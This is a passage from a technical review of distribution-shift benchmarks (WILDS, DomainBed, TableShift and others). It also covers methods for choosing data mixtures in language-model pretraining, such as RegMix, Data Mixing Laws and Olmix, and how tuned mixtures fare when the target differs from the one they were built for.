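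Koh and colleagues also tried heuristic class weights on iWildCam, giving every species the same total weight. Macro F1 fell from 31.0 to 26.2 on new cameras and from 47.0 to 42.2 on the training cameras, even though this weighting seems well suited to a score that counts all species equally. One possible reason is that some rare species have only a few training photographs from a few places, so large weights make the model more likely to memorise those pictures and their backgrounds.

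Labelled target data helped much more. When the researchers moved one of the Camelyon17 test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 per cent. That slide contained only about 6 per cent of the test images.

### Where WILDS scores stand now

Scores have risen well above the 2020 baselines, and pretrained models account for much of the rise. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares ways to fine-tune CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. None of these methods reweights the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning of a medium-sized CLIP model scored 35.6 on iWildCam's new cameras and 40.2 on the worst region of FMoW. The paper's own method, which discourages the use of features that were inactive before fine-tuning, scored 38.1 and 42.8. A simple penalty on changes in the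 model's features also scored 42.8 on FMoW.

Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a table compiled from papers, has an even higher top score of 46, which a larger CLIP model reached in 2022. Another large model scored 41.4 with ordinary training, so model size and pretraining probably explain most of the improvement over the original 31.0.

The top result in Wizwand's table *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* is 95.4 per cent, from 2024. ERM with targeted augmentation, which randomly changes the training images to imitate the expected shift, scored 92.1 per cent. Random colour changes can imitate stains that no training hospital used, which reweighting the existing images cannot do. Both tables combine results from different models and training data, so they are better evidence of what scores are possible than of which method is best.

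### DomainBed and the choice of hyperparameters

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, another widely used suite. It uses seven image datasets and holds out one domain at a time, for example training on photographs, paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches. When every method had the same network and tuning effort, none, including group DRO, beat ERM by more than about one point on average. The gains over ERM that earlier papers reported may therefore have come partly from poorly tuned baselines.

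Koh and colleagues report that in DomainBed, choosing hyperparameters with validation data from the training domains produced better models than choosing them with data from a held-out domain. In WILDS, using a held-out domain worked as well or better. They suggest that this may be because DomainBed has fewer domains, which can differ greatly from one another. Performance on cartoons may not predict performance on photographs well, whereas 32 randomly chosen cameras in WILDS are likely to present the same sort of difficulties as another 48.

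Results from a single validation domain can also be misleading. On Camelyon17, CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2 per cent at the validation hospital, compared with 84.9 for ERM, so a developer relying on those scores would have chosen one of them. At the test hospital they were the two worst methods, scoring 59.5 and 64.2 per cent respectively, compared with 70.3 for ERM.

### Scarce groups, tables and time

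Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data in *Change is Hard* (2023), training more than 10,000 models. They distinguish four problems that can make a model fail on a group:

- An irrelevant feature predicts the label in training, such as a water background in pictures of waterbirds.
- One class is scarce.
- A group defined by some other attribute is scarce.
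- A group is missing from training altogether.

The methods, several of which reweight or resample the data, raised accuracy on the worst-off group mainly for the first two problems. Little improvement is expected for a missing group, since it has no examples to weight. Many of the methods also rely on validation data with group labels. The researchers found that, without such labels, a developer can do surprisingly well by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. They also found that raising the worst group's accuracy can make other measures worse, so a developer should decide in advance which errors matter most.

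TableShift, from 2023, contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data, in areas such as finance, education and health. The shifts include changes of place, time and population. Robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the target, but they also lowered accuracy on the training distribution. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. A model that falls from 85 to 75 per cent has a larger gap than one that falls from 80 to 74, but it is more accurate on the target.

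The size of the gap in TableShift was closely related to how much the class frequencies changed. Class weights might therefore help, but in TableShift the developer has no target data to estimate the new frequencies from.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests models on data from later years than their training data. Its five datasets cover yearbook photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers. Performance averaged about 20 per cent lower on the later data, and none of the 13 methods tested, including group DRO, reliably prevented the drop. Jeong and colleagues obtained their improvement with age-based weights on the same yearbook photographs. TiC-LM, a benchmark for language models, also tests for change over time.

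### Suites that control the shift

Natural shifts usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure. Some newer suites control the change directly. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides one collection of about 45,000 driving scenes in different ways to test models that predict how vehicles and pedestrians will move. One function scores or describes every scene, and another holds out the extreme cases. One benchmark holds out scenes with the most irrelevant road users, another those with the greatest safety relevance, and a third those with unusual road layouts. A random split of the same data is the no-shift reference.

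The suite scores both how good a model's predictions are and how well they hold up. The second score, stability, compares a model's errors under the shift with its errors under the random split. For $M$ error measures it is

$$\frac1M\sum_m\sqrt{\frac{e_m^{\text{random, val}}}{e_m^{\text{shift, val}}}\cdot\frac{e_m^{\text{random, test}}}{e_m^{\text{shift, test}}}}$$

where $e_m$ is the error on the validation or test set. A score of 1 means that the model did as well overall as it did without the shift.

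In the benchmark with irrelevant road users, the test set consists of the scenes that had the most of these road users, with them removed. Averaged over the models, the error in predicted final position was 21 per cent higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, compared with under 1 per cent for the random split. The model MTR still had a stability of 0.991, because the score includes the collision rate. That rate fell by 39 per cent, probably because there were fewer road users left to collide with.

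If the collision rate were excluded, MTR's stability score would be about 0.93. Wayformer's would fall from 0.917 to about 0.86, and AutoBot's would rise from 0.824 to about 0.86. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so some of the remaining differences may be due to chance.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 42 kinds of change to simulated robot tasks, 22 of them before the robot starts and 20 while it is working. Changes before the start lowered the success rates of 17 robot-control models by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes during the task lowered them by 17 to 33. The changes also altered the models' ranking. FastWAM succeeded more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ on the original tasks (97.8 per cent against 93.3) but less often when conditions changed during the task (70.1 per cent against 73.8).

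More varied training data did not necessarily help. A version of the OpenVLA-OFT model trained only on the original tasks had an average success rate of 59.3 per cent when conditions changed before a task started. A version also trained on LIBERO-Plus, an earlier collection of altered tasks, averaged 59.2 per cent.

### Crossing training mixtures with test shifts

None of these suites varies the mixture weights systematically. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do so in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, for models that predict how physical systems such as waves and fluids change over time. They generated data for eight kinds of system, using five levels of how fast the system changes between frames and five levels of how complex its starting state is, which gives 25 test conditions. Training covers only three of them: slow and simple, medium in both, and fast and complex.

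The researchers compared three training mixtures of the same total size: one that favours the simple condition, one with equal shares and one that favours the complex condition. They trained 20 versions of five model designs on each mixture. The table shows the average relative error, where lower is better.

| Test conditions | Mostly simple | Equal shares | Mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
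| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Unfamiliar speed | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Unfamiliar starting state | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Both unfamiliar | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

The mostly simple mixture was the worst in every row. Equal shares and the mostly complex mixture had almost the same average error, but their results differed by condition. Compared with equal shares, the mostly complex mixture reduced error by 9.5 per cent for fast systems with complex starting states and increased it by 7.6 per cent for slow systems with simple ones. Switching between these two mixtures mostly improved predictions in some conditions and worsened them in others, so the better choice depends on the conditions in which the model will be used.

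No mixture came close to removing the effect of an unfamiliar speed. Chu and colleagues also divide each model's error under shift by its error on the training conditions, and report that this ratio is higher for the mostly complex mixture than for the mostly simple one. When both speed and starting state are unfamiliar, the ratio is 4.96 for the mostly complex mixture and 4.36 for the mostly simple one. But the mostly complex mixture has the lower error under shift, 0.416 compared with 0.429, so a developer who cares about accuracy would still prefer it to the mostly simple one.

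The average ratio also overstates the typical case. With equal shares, the mean for these doubly unfamiliar conditions is about 4.8, but the median is only 1.6. Some systems are so easy under familiar conditions that even a small error elsewhere produces a very large ratio.

### How a benchmark can mislead

A developer who selects models by their scores on the test target can get an apparent improvement by chance alone. On Camelyon17, ten ERM runs that differed only in their random seeds averaged 70.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If such scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs will score about 80 per cent on average. Reporting only that run would make ERM look far better than any method that Koh and colleagues tested. Group DRO's average of 68.4 per cent, also from ten runs, is not clearly different from ERM's, since this variation gives the difference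 a standard error of about 3 points.

Relying on one test split is a problem even when runs are repeated, because the measured effect of a shift can vary between splits. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the Camelyon17 baseline and obtained 96.6 per cent on validation data from the training hospitals, but 78.7 and 67.3 per cent at the two held-out hospitals. The estimated drop due to the shift is therefore about 18 or 29 points, depending on which hospital is the target.

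*PRISM* (2026) tested eight pretrained pathology models on all 20 ordered pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, training on one hospital and testing on the other. The test hospital mostly determined how well the models' predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies. Each hospital supplies only about ten slides, and two or three of those slides contain most of its tumour images, so a test set of 85,000 images from one hospital contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

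Pretraining can remove part of the shift without anyone noticing. The full Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides from the same five hospitals, and WILDS uses only 50 of them. A model pretrained on the remaining slides could learn the test hospital's staining without seeing any test images. WILDS therefore has a separate track for Camelyon17 models trained from scratch.

Recent papers differ in whether they use pretrained models. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses features from a pretrained pathology model and states that its results are not a standard WILDS entry. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains from scratch on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Pretraining on relevant data is an advantage for someone choosing a model to use, but it becomes a problem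 when researchers comparing methods credit the resulting gain to a weighting method.

An average can hide a group on which the model fails. The ERM model for CivilComments was right 92.2 per cent of the time overall but only 56.0 per cent on its worst group. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 58.9 per cent of trials across all the changes made before a trial began, but in none of the trials with altered action execution. Worst-group scores, however, rest on fewer examples. On CivilComments, the worst-group score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across repeated runs, compared with 0.1 for the average.

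Finally, the two scores being compared may be measured differently. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.991 for a camera-trap model on data like its training data and 0.902 on other datasets. The first score is for images already cropped to the animal, while the second is for whole images, in which the system must first find the animal. On whole images similar to the training data, the system had an F1 of 0.916, but many of its counted errors were detections of real animals that nobody had labelled. The drop to 0.902 is about 9 points from 0.991 and about 1 point from 0.916, and neither difference isolates the effect of the shift.

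## Setting a mixture for language-model training

Developers have to choose the data mixture before training a language model, and a full training run is too expensive to repeat for every candidate mixture. Most start from a rule of thumb. Some then refine it with a batch of small training runs, which costs more and still requires them to decide what the model will be used for.

### Rules of thumb

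A common default is to set each source's share of the training tokens in proportion to its size. If source $j$ has $N_j$ tokens and training uses $R$ tokens in total, a share of $p_j$ means $p_jR/N_j$ passes over that source. Under the default, this number is the same for every source. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that this keeps the number of passes over the most-repeated source as low as possible. The rule assumes that each source matters in proportion to its size.

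Developers who want to balance small and large domains may give each domain an equal share, but the mixture then depends on how the data is divided into domains. If the domains are web text, code and scientific papers, web text gets a third of the training data. If web text is split into news and forums, those two domains together get half.

Equal shares also make the model reread small domains many times. Developers of multilingual models often compromise with temperature sampling, which turns each language's share by size $q_i$ into

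$$p_i=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 gives each language a share proportional to the size of its data, and a very high temperature approaches equal shares. mBERT was trained at 1.43, XLM-R and mT5 at 3.33, and mmBERT at a temperature that rose from 1.43 to 3.33 during training. These values were chosen to help rare languages and are not estimates of how often people will use each one.

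UniMax, another rule for multilingual data, gives languages equal shares but caps the number of passes over each. The cap is meant to stop models from overfitting to languages with little text. Suppose three languages have 90, 9 and 1 billion tokens, and the training budget is 100 billion.

| Rule | Large language | Medium language | Small language | Passes over the small one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
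| Shares by size | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| Temperature 1.43 | 80% | 16% | 3% | About 3 |
| Temperature 3.33 | 57% | 28% | 15% | About 15 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |
| Equal shares, at most four passes | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4 |

Some evidence supports a cap of four passes over the same text. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes did almost no harm.

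### Raising the share of trusted sources

Developers also give more weight to sources they trust. GPT-3's developers did this with Wikipedia because they considered it high in quality, according to *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). This assumes that the text people judge to be good is also the text that most improves the model on its target.

The RegMix experiments cast doubt on that assumption. The researchers trained 64 models with a billion parameters each on different mixtures of the Pile, which includes web text, code, court opinions and scientific papers. Loss on ordinary web text predicted benchmark scores better than loss on Wikipedia, which the researchers had expected to be the best guide. A model trained only on the Pile's web text averaged 46.8 per cent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 per cent for one trained with the weights the Pile's creators chose by hand. However,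 the benchmarks mostly test reading and common sense, so their scores reflect little of what a model learns from code or law.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a hand-set recipe in unusual detail. They wanted models that were good at French as well as English, so English made up 54 to 65 per cent of the tokens, French 24 to 39 and code 8 to 14. They lacked the resources for a separate run to test each idea, so they changed the mixture during training, using up to six in succession. Filtered web text made up 70 to 80 per cent of the early mixtures. Later ones contained more educational code, synthetic textbooks and mathematics. Instruction data, such as questions with answers, rose from under 2 per cent in the second mixture to about 20 per cent in the fifth.

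The large increase in instruction data did not significantly improve benchmark results. This is only weak evidence against the increase, because the learning rate and the amount of earlier training also changed. A trusted source can also be skewed towards a particular target. Godey and colleagues cite Wettig and colleagues, who showed that FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of web pages chosen for educational value, favours subjects that appear in benchmarks. The Gaperon team therefore combined it with web text chosen for more general quality.

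Rules of thumb take almost no compute and are hard to beat consistently. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Aioli* that no existing method always did better than simple stratified sampling, which draws equally from each group.

### The small-run method

The usual alternative is to run many cheap experiments and fit a function to the results:

1. Divide the data into $m$ domains and choose $K$ different mixtures. RegMix and Olmix draw them at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that sum to one, and centre it on shares by size.
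2. Train a small proxy model on each mixture and score it on the target text or tasks.
3. Fit a function that predicts the score from the shares.
4. Find the shares with the best predicted score, subject to any limits on repetition.
5. Train the full-size model on those shares.

*Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats rules of thumb as a special case of this approach that skips the search. The other methods depend on their proxies ranking mixtures in the same order as the full-size model would.

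RegMix, a well-known version, trained 512 proxies of nominally a million parameters, each on a billion tokens from 17 domains of the Pile. It fitted an ensemble of decision trees to predict the loss on web text, used the ensemble to score a large pool of simulated mixtures, and averaged the best 100. For billion-parameter models, the predicted ranking of 64 unseen mixtures had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The chosen mixture averaged 47.3 per cent on the 14 benchmarks, 2.2 points above the hand-chosen weights but only 0.5 above training on web text alone.

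### The log-linear law

Decision trees can fit almost any shape, but they need many runs. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a simple formula instead. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For more domains, they compared four formulas and chose one that was both accurate and short. In the notation of *Olmix*, it is

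$$f_i(p)=c_i+\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m A_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

- $f_i(p)$ is the loss on task or validation domain $i$ after training on mixture $p$.
- $p_j$ is the share of training domain $j$.
- $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove at this model size and training length.
- $A_{ij}$ describes how domain $j$ affects task $i$. The lower it is compared with the other coefficients for that task, the more the domain helps.

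*Data Mixing Laws* also has a factor $k_i$ in front of the exponential. When $k_i$ is positive, adding $\ln k_i$ to every $A_{ij}$ has the same effect, because the shares sum to one. Ye's team rejected a power law, the usual choice in studies of model size, because it predicts an infinite loss when a domain's share is zero. Models still do reasonably well on such a domain because they learn from related text.

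Moving a share $s$ from domain $a$ to domain $b$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $\exp(s(A_{ib}-A_{ia}))$. Take a made-up example with two domains, web text and code, where $p$ is the share of code:

$$f_{\text{code}}=0.5+e^{-2p}, \qquad f_{\text{questions}}=0.6+e^{-(1-p)}$$

Raising the share of code in the mixture from 10 to 30 per cent lowers the loss on coding from 1.32 to 1.05 and raises the loss on general questions from 1.01 to 1.10. If the two tasks count equally, the average loss is lowest when code makes up 56 per cent of the mixture.

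For a single task, the best mixture under the law always contains as much as possible of the domain with the lowest coefficient. A balanced mixture results only from combining tasks or limiting domain shares. The law also ranks the domains in the same order for a given task whatever else is in the mixture, so it cannot describe a domain that is useful only in combination with another.

Such domains may exist. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, fitted the RegMix results with a formula that has a term for each domain and each pair of domains:

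$$\sum_i\beta_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of domain $i$. Several domains that looked weak on their own became useful in combination, especially with web text. For 17 domains the full formula has 153 terms, so Mao and Du used a penalty that sets weak terms to zero. Even with the penalty, the formula needs far more runs than the log-linear law. In a simulation, they chose the proxy mixtures deliberately instead of at random and could still recover the order of the mixtures with about a quarter fewer than the original 512 runs.

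### The Olmix configuration study

Papers on the small-run method differ on nearly every setting and often give no reason for their choices. *Olmix* compares the options, using experiments run during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Most of the experiments used web text divided into 24 topics, with target models of a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *Olmix* scores each model on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, using bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length (lower is better).

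Proxies with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as the target models, with a rank correlation above 0.89. Proxies with a million parameters reached only 0.73. Chen and colleagues inspected RegMix's public code and found that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain why RegMix appears to contradict this result.

The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. With $m$ domains, the log-linear law has $m+1$ unknowns for each task, so it needs at least $m+1$ runs. The team tried one to five times this minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. With at least three times the minimum, the chosen mixtures were almost as good as the best one found in the same set of trials. The team therefore recommends $K\ge3(m+1)$ runs, which is 75 for 24 domains. It cannot rule out that a much better mixture exists outside those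 it found.

The best formula depended on the number of runs. A power law called BiMix fitted best with 25 runs, and the log-linear law did best with 75 or more. Decision trees needed more than the 118 runs available in this comparison, which may explain why they did well with RegMix's 512. Fitting a separate function to each task and averaging the predictions also helped, giving 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.774 for one function fitted to the average score.

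| Choice | RegMix | Data Mixing Laws | Olmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy size (parameters) | 1 million in name, nearer 15 million in the code | 70 to 410 million | 30 million |
| Mixtures tried | 512 for 17 domains | 20 for 7 domains | $3(m+1)$, so 54 for 17 domains and 24 for 7 |
| Fitted function | Decision trees | Log-linear law | Log-linear law for each task |
| Link to the full-size model | Assumes the same ranking | Extrapolates each loss to the full size and length | Assumes the same ranking |
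| Final mixture | Average of the 100 best candidates | Best candidate found by search | Exact minimum, with a penalty and a cap |

The extrapolation in Data Mixing Laws takes more compute but produced a good mixture in its main test. A billion-parameter model trained on that mixture of RedPajama data needed 73 per cent of the steps to reach the final loss that RedPajama's default mixture achieved on the Pile, the target dataset.

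### Why straying from shares by size needs a penalty

Olmix chooses the final mixture by solving

$$\min_p\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat f_i(p)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p_j\le\frac{kN_j}{R}$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the fitted function for task $i$, $p_0$ is the mixture with shares by size, and $k$ is the largest allowed number of passes. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two mixtures, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

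Without the penalty, the solver found the mixture with the best predicted score, but models trained on the mixtures chosen with a penalty of $\lambda=0.05$ had better real scores. Every fitted function has errors, and a solver that minimizes the prediction tends to choose a mixture that those errors make look too good. The penalty keeps the solution closer to shares by size, where the proxy mixtures are centred and the predictions are probably more reliable. The strongest penalty tested was 0.05, so the best value may be higher.

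The cap matters when a useful domain is small. If code is 5 per cent of the available tokens and training uses as many tokens as are available, a 40 per cent share would require eight passes over the code. A cap of four passes limits its share to 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues got the best result (0.765) by applying the cap only in the last step. When they also excluded proxy mixtures that exceeded the cap, the result worsened to 0.786, probably because the remaining proxies covered too narrow a range.

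*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that proxies can respect a cap and still cover a wide range of mixtures. It puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap until the shares reach 100 per cent, leaving out the rest. With 288 domains, mixtures drawn from a Dirichlet distribution had to stay close to shares by size to satisfy the caps, and no formula fitted their results well, even with 1,024 proxies. With LinMix's more extreme mixtures, a linear formula was enough. The resulting model answered 51.1 per cent of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 44.9 for RegMix, 43.5 for Olmix and 43.6 for shares by size.

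### How the choice of tasks shapes the mixture

A fitted function predicts only the score it was fitted to. In the made-up example, if general questions counted four times as much as coding, the best share of code would fall from 56 to 10 per cent, even though neither curve had changed. So the task weights in effect describe the target, intentionally or not. *Olmix* averages over 52 tasks, counting some subtasks, such as individual programming languages, as separate tasks. Splitting a benchmark into more subtasks would give it more influence over the mixture, just as splitting a domain does when all domains get equal shares.

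Baniecki and colleagues tested how much the target matters by choosing a separate mixture for each of three benchmarks: HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation of a text), MBPP (writing short Python programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They used 40 domains of web text, mathematics and code, and trained 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens. In the first row below, all three scores come from one model. In the other rows, each score comes from a model whose mixture was chosen for that benchmark.

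| Mixture | HellaSwag | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by size | 63.2% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| RegMix | 65.9% | 30.4% | 13.5% |
| Olmix | 66.7% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| LinMix | 69.6% | 44.4% | 33.7% |

RegMix did much worse on mathematics than shares set by dataset size, even though GSM8K was its target. It produced similar mixtures for all three target benchmarks, while LinMix raised the shares of programming languages for MBPP and of mathematics and science for GSM8K. The team trained only one model per mixture, so the small differences may be due to chance. They were also testing their own method against its rivals.

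A mixture can also fit its benchmark too closely to be useful elsewhere. In an experiment with 24 web topics, the LinMix mixture for HellaSwag filled four to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. The *Olmix* paper cites adult content as an example of a topic that the best mixtures may leave out.

If the target is a sample of real user queries, the domains it contains may be unknown. *Data Mixing Laws* therefore treats the target as a blend of hidden domains and fits their shares along with the other coefficients. When the fit included at least as many hidden domains as there were real ones, its predictions were more accurate than those from fitting each known domain separately.

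Difficult tasks may need larger proxy models. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies become inaccurate when developers optimise for mathematics and code together, because they have had too little training to show a difference between mixtures. Measuring bits per byte reduces this problem, since the probability a model assigns to a correct answer can rise long before the model can produce one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes experiments with far larger proxies. Each experiment used about 60 proxies with about 0.5 billion parameters each, and trained each one on about 60 billion tokens, for a total of about 3.6 trillion tokens. The search still started from a mixture designed by hand.

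### What to record with a mixture

A list of percentages does not show what training run a mixture was designed for. A 20 per cent share from a source of 50 billion tokens means four passes over that source in a run of 1 trillion tokens, and 20 passes in a run of 5 trillion. The training settings of small proxy models can also change which data looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of the same web collection and found that a slightly higher learning rate reversed which one looked better. Across 23 datasets, training proxy models at very low learning rates made their rankings agree much better with those of larger, carefully tuned models.

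Anyone who publishes or stores a mixture should record:

- the intended use, and the tasks or validation text that stood in for it, with the metric and the weight of each task;
- how the domains were defined, the version of each source, and its size in tokens after filtering and removal of duplicates;
- the size of the full model, its total training tokens, and the number of passes over each domain;
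- the rule of thumb or hand-set starting point, and the reason for any share that someone raised or lowered;
- for small-run methods, the size, number, training length and learning rate of the proxies, how their mixtures were drawn, the fitted function, and any cap or penalty;
- the predicted score, the real score, and the score of a model trained on shares by size or equal shares with the same budget, with the number of runs behind each.

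## When the target differs from what the mixture was built for

Tuning a mixture to one target helps if people use the model as expected, but it can cost more than it gains if they don't. Suppose a model trains on two domains and has two tasks, and $p$ is the first domain's share of the training data. Under the log-linear law, the part of the loss that the mixture can change might be $e^{-2p}$ on the first task and $e^{-2(1-p)}$ on the second. If the first task makes up 80 per cent of the target, the developer minimises

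$$0.8\,e^{-2p}+0.2\,e^{-2(1-p)}$$

and the best share is $p=0.847$. The table gives the average loss if the target later turns out to be different.

| Mixture | Target 80/20, as expected | Target 50/50 | Target 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for 80/20 | 0.294 | 0.460 | 0.625 |
| Equal shares | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Compared with equal shares, tuning lowers the loss by 0.074 if the developer is right about the target and raises it by 0.257 if the proportions are reversed. The tuned mixture beats equal shares only when the first task makes up more than two-thirds of the target. If 80/20 and 20/80 were the only possible targets, the developer would need to be at least 78 per cent sure of 80/20 for tuning to give the lower expected loss. The loss with equal shares is the same for every target here because the two curves are mirror images. If one task were harder than the other, it would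 change with the target.

With real data, too, the best mixture depends heavily on the target. In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) trained models on six mixtures of C4 web text and a collection called Knowledge Pile, and measured the loss on 20 kinds of text. The best mixture differed from one kind of text to another, and the whole ranking often changed. But for any one kind of text, the ranking was almost identical for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the target therefore affected the ranking much more than making the model about 20 times larger.

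### The same optimisers with and without a gap

In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang and colleagues compared equal shares with five mixture optimisers in three settings. They used SlimPajama, a collection with seven domains: arXiv papers, books, C4, CommonCrawl, GitHub code, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

- Matching target: the target weights all seven domains equally, and each domain has enough text for equal shares without much repetition.
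- Held-out target: the target is CommonCrawl, which the researchers removed from the training pool.
- Scarce data: the target again weights the domains equally, but the whole pool has only 300 million tokens, so equal shares repeat small domains such as arXiv and Wikipedia many times.

The table gives the final perplexity on the target, where lower is better. The results for 160-million-parameter models are averages of five runs. At 1.1 billion parameters, the researchers tested only one optimiser, TANDEM, which several of them had helped to develop.

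| Setting | Equal shares, 160M | Five optimisers, 160M | Equal shares, 1.1B | TANDEM, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching target | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 | 17.16 | 17.05 |
| Held-out target | 49.19 | 40.2 to 41.1 | 40.03 | 34.72 |
| Scarce data | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 | 28.14 | 25.85 |

The first row agrees with the theory that, with unlimited data, no mixture beats one that matches the target. But models with similar averages can perform very differently on individual domains. With the matching target, the optimiser DoGE lowered perplexity on CommonCrawl from 42.70 to 36.81 and on books from 39.61 to 35.49, but raised it on Wikipedia from 20.00 to 23.92 and on GitHub from 5.16 to 6.70. DoGE had the worst average of the five, at 20.17, and the difference from equal shares is larger than chance would easily explain. A developer whose users mostly wanted web text would still have preferred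 its model.

In the held-out setting, the optimisers could use the related web text in C4, and their models did better on CommonCrawl than the model trained on equal shares of all seven domains. That model scored 42.70, even though CommonCrawl made up a seventh of its training data. A large share of a closely related source therefore helped more than a small share of the target itself.

The optimisers' gains on scarce data come instead from reducing repetition. The domain shares already match the target, but the model overfits the text repeated most often in training. Some domains again get worse while the average improves. With Skill-It, average perplexity fell from 28.60 to 27.38, but perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 33.90 to 49.46.

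Wang and colleagues argue that the gains under distribution shift are lasting because they persisted at the largest training budget. According to the listed settings, that budget was only about 0.66 billion tokens (40,000 steps of eight 2,048-token sequences). By a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller model would need 3.2 billion tokens and the larger one 22 billion. The experiments therefore don't show whether the difference between mixtures would narrow in a training run of normal length.

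### What the optimisers knew about the target

All five optimisers chose a mixture for a stated target. DoGE, for example, raises the share of domains that it estimates will reduce the target loss. In the held-out setting, the optimisers must therefore have had some information about CommonCrawl, even though the training pool contained none of its text. Wang and colleagues do not say which CommonCrawl sample each optimiser used, or whether that sample overlapped with the final test text.

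Overlap between the two samples probably would not explain a gain of 9 points, because an optimiser that sets only six shares can memorise little of a sample. The experiment shows that a developer who has text from the target can find a better mixture than equal shares, but not that a mixture chosen without such text would hold up when the target changes. In the two-task example, the experiment corresponds to the fall from 0.368 to 0.294, not to the case in which the developer guessed wrong.

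The comparison also favoured the optimisers in two ways. The researchers adjusted how strongly Skill-It and Aioli pull their mixtures towards equal shares, and used a weaker pull in the two settings with a gap. They also did not test a rule of thumb informed by the target. Someone who knew the target was CommonCrawl could have manually assigned most of the training budget to C4, and might have achieved much of the same gain.

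A second experiment more clearly separates the effect of knowing the target from the effect of the selection method. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath. Each selection method kept 60 per cent of a pool of 5 billion tokens. When the target was a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, two methods that used target examples, RHO-1 and BLADE, averaged 27.1 and 31.3 per cent on eight mathematics benchmarks. Training on the whole pool gave 17.2 per cent. Three methods that did not use target examples scored between 14.3 and 14.9 per cent, below the 16.4 per cent for random selection.

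When the target was more OpenWebMath, RHO-1 scored 14.5 per cent and BLADE 17.5 per cent. So target examples helped little when the pool already matched the target.

Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) describe their use of target data more fully in *MixMin*. Their method uses little compute to train one model on each source, then finds the blend of the models' predictions that best fits a sample from the target. The blend's weights become the mixture weights. They tested the method on three sets of questions and on OpenWebMath, using a random 80 per cent of each question set to find the weights. For a model with 410 million parameters, these weights lowered the target loss by 1 to 5 per cent, and the search used 0.15 per cent as much compute as the training run. On the same scale, TANDEM's improvement on held-out CommonCrawl was about 5 per cent.

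Thudi and colleagues also note that methods that choose mixture weights without target data do not consistently beat weighting sources by size or weighting them equally on specific tasks.

### The loss-gap diagnostic

Before searching for better mixture weights, a developer can check whether a simple baseline mixture already suits the target. Wang and colleagues propose comparing a baseline model's loss on the target with its loss on its training text. If the losses differ by more than the difficulty of the text would explain, a better mixture may exist.

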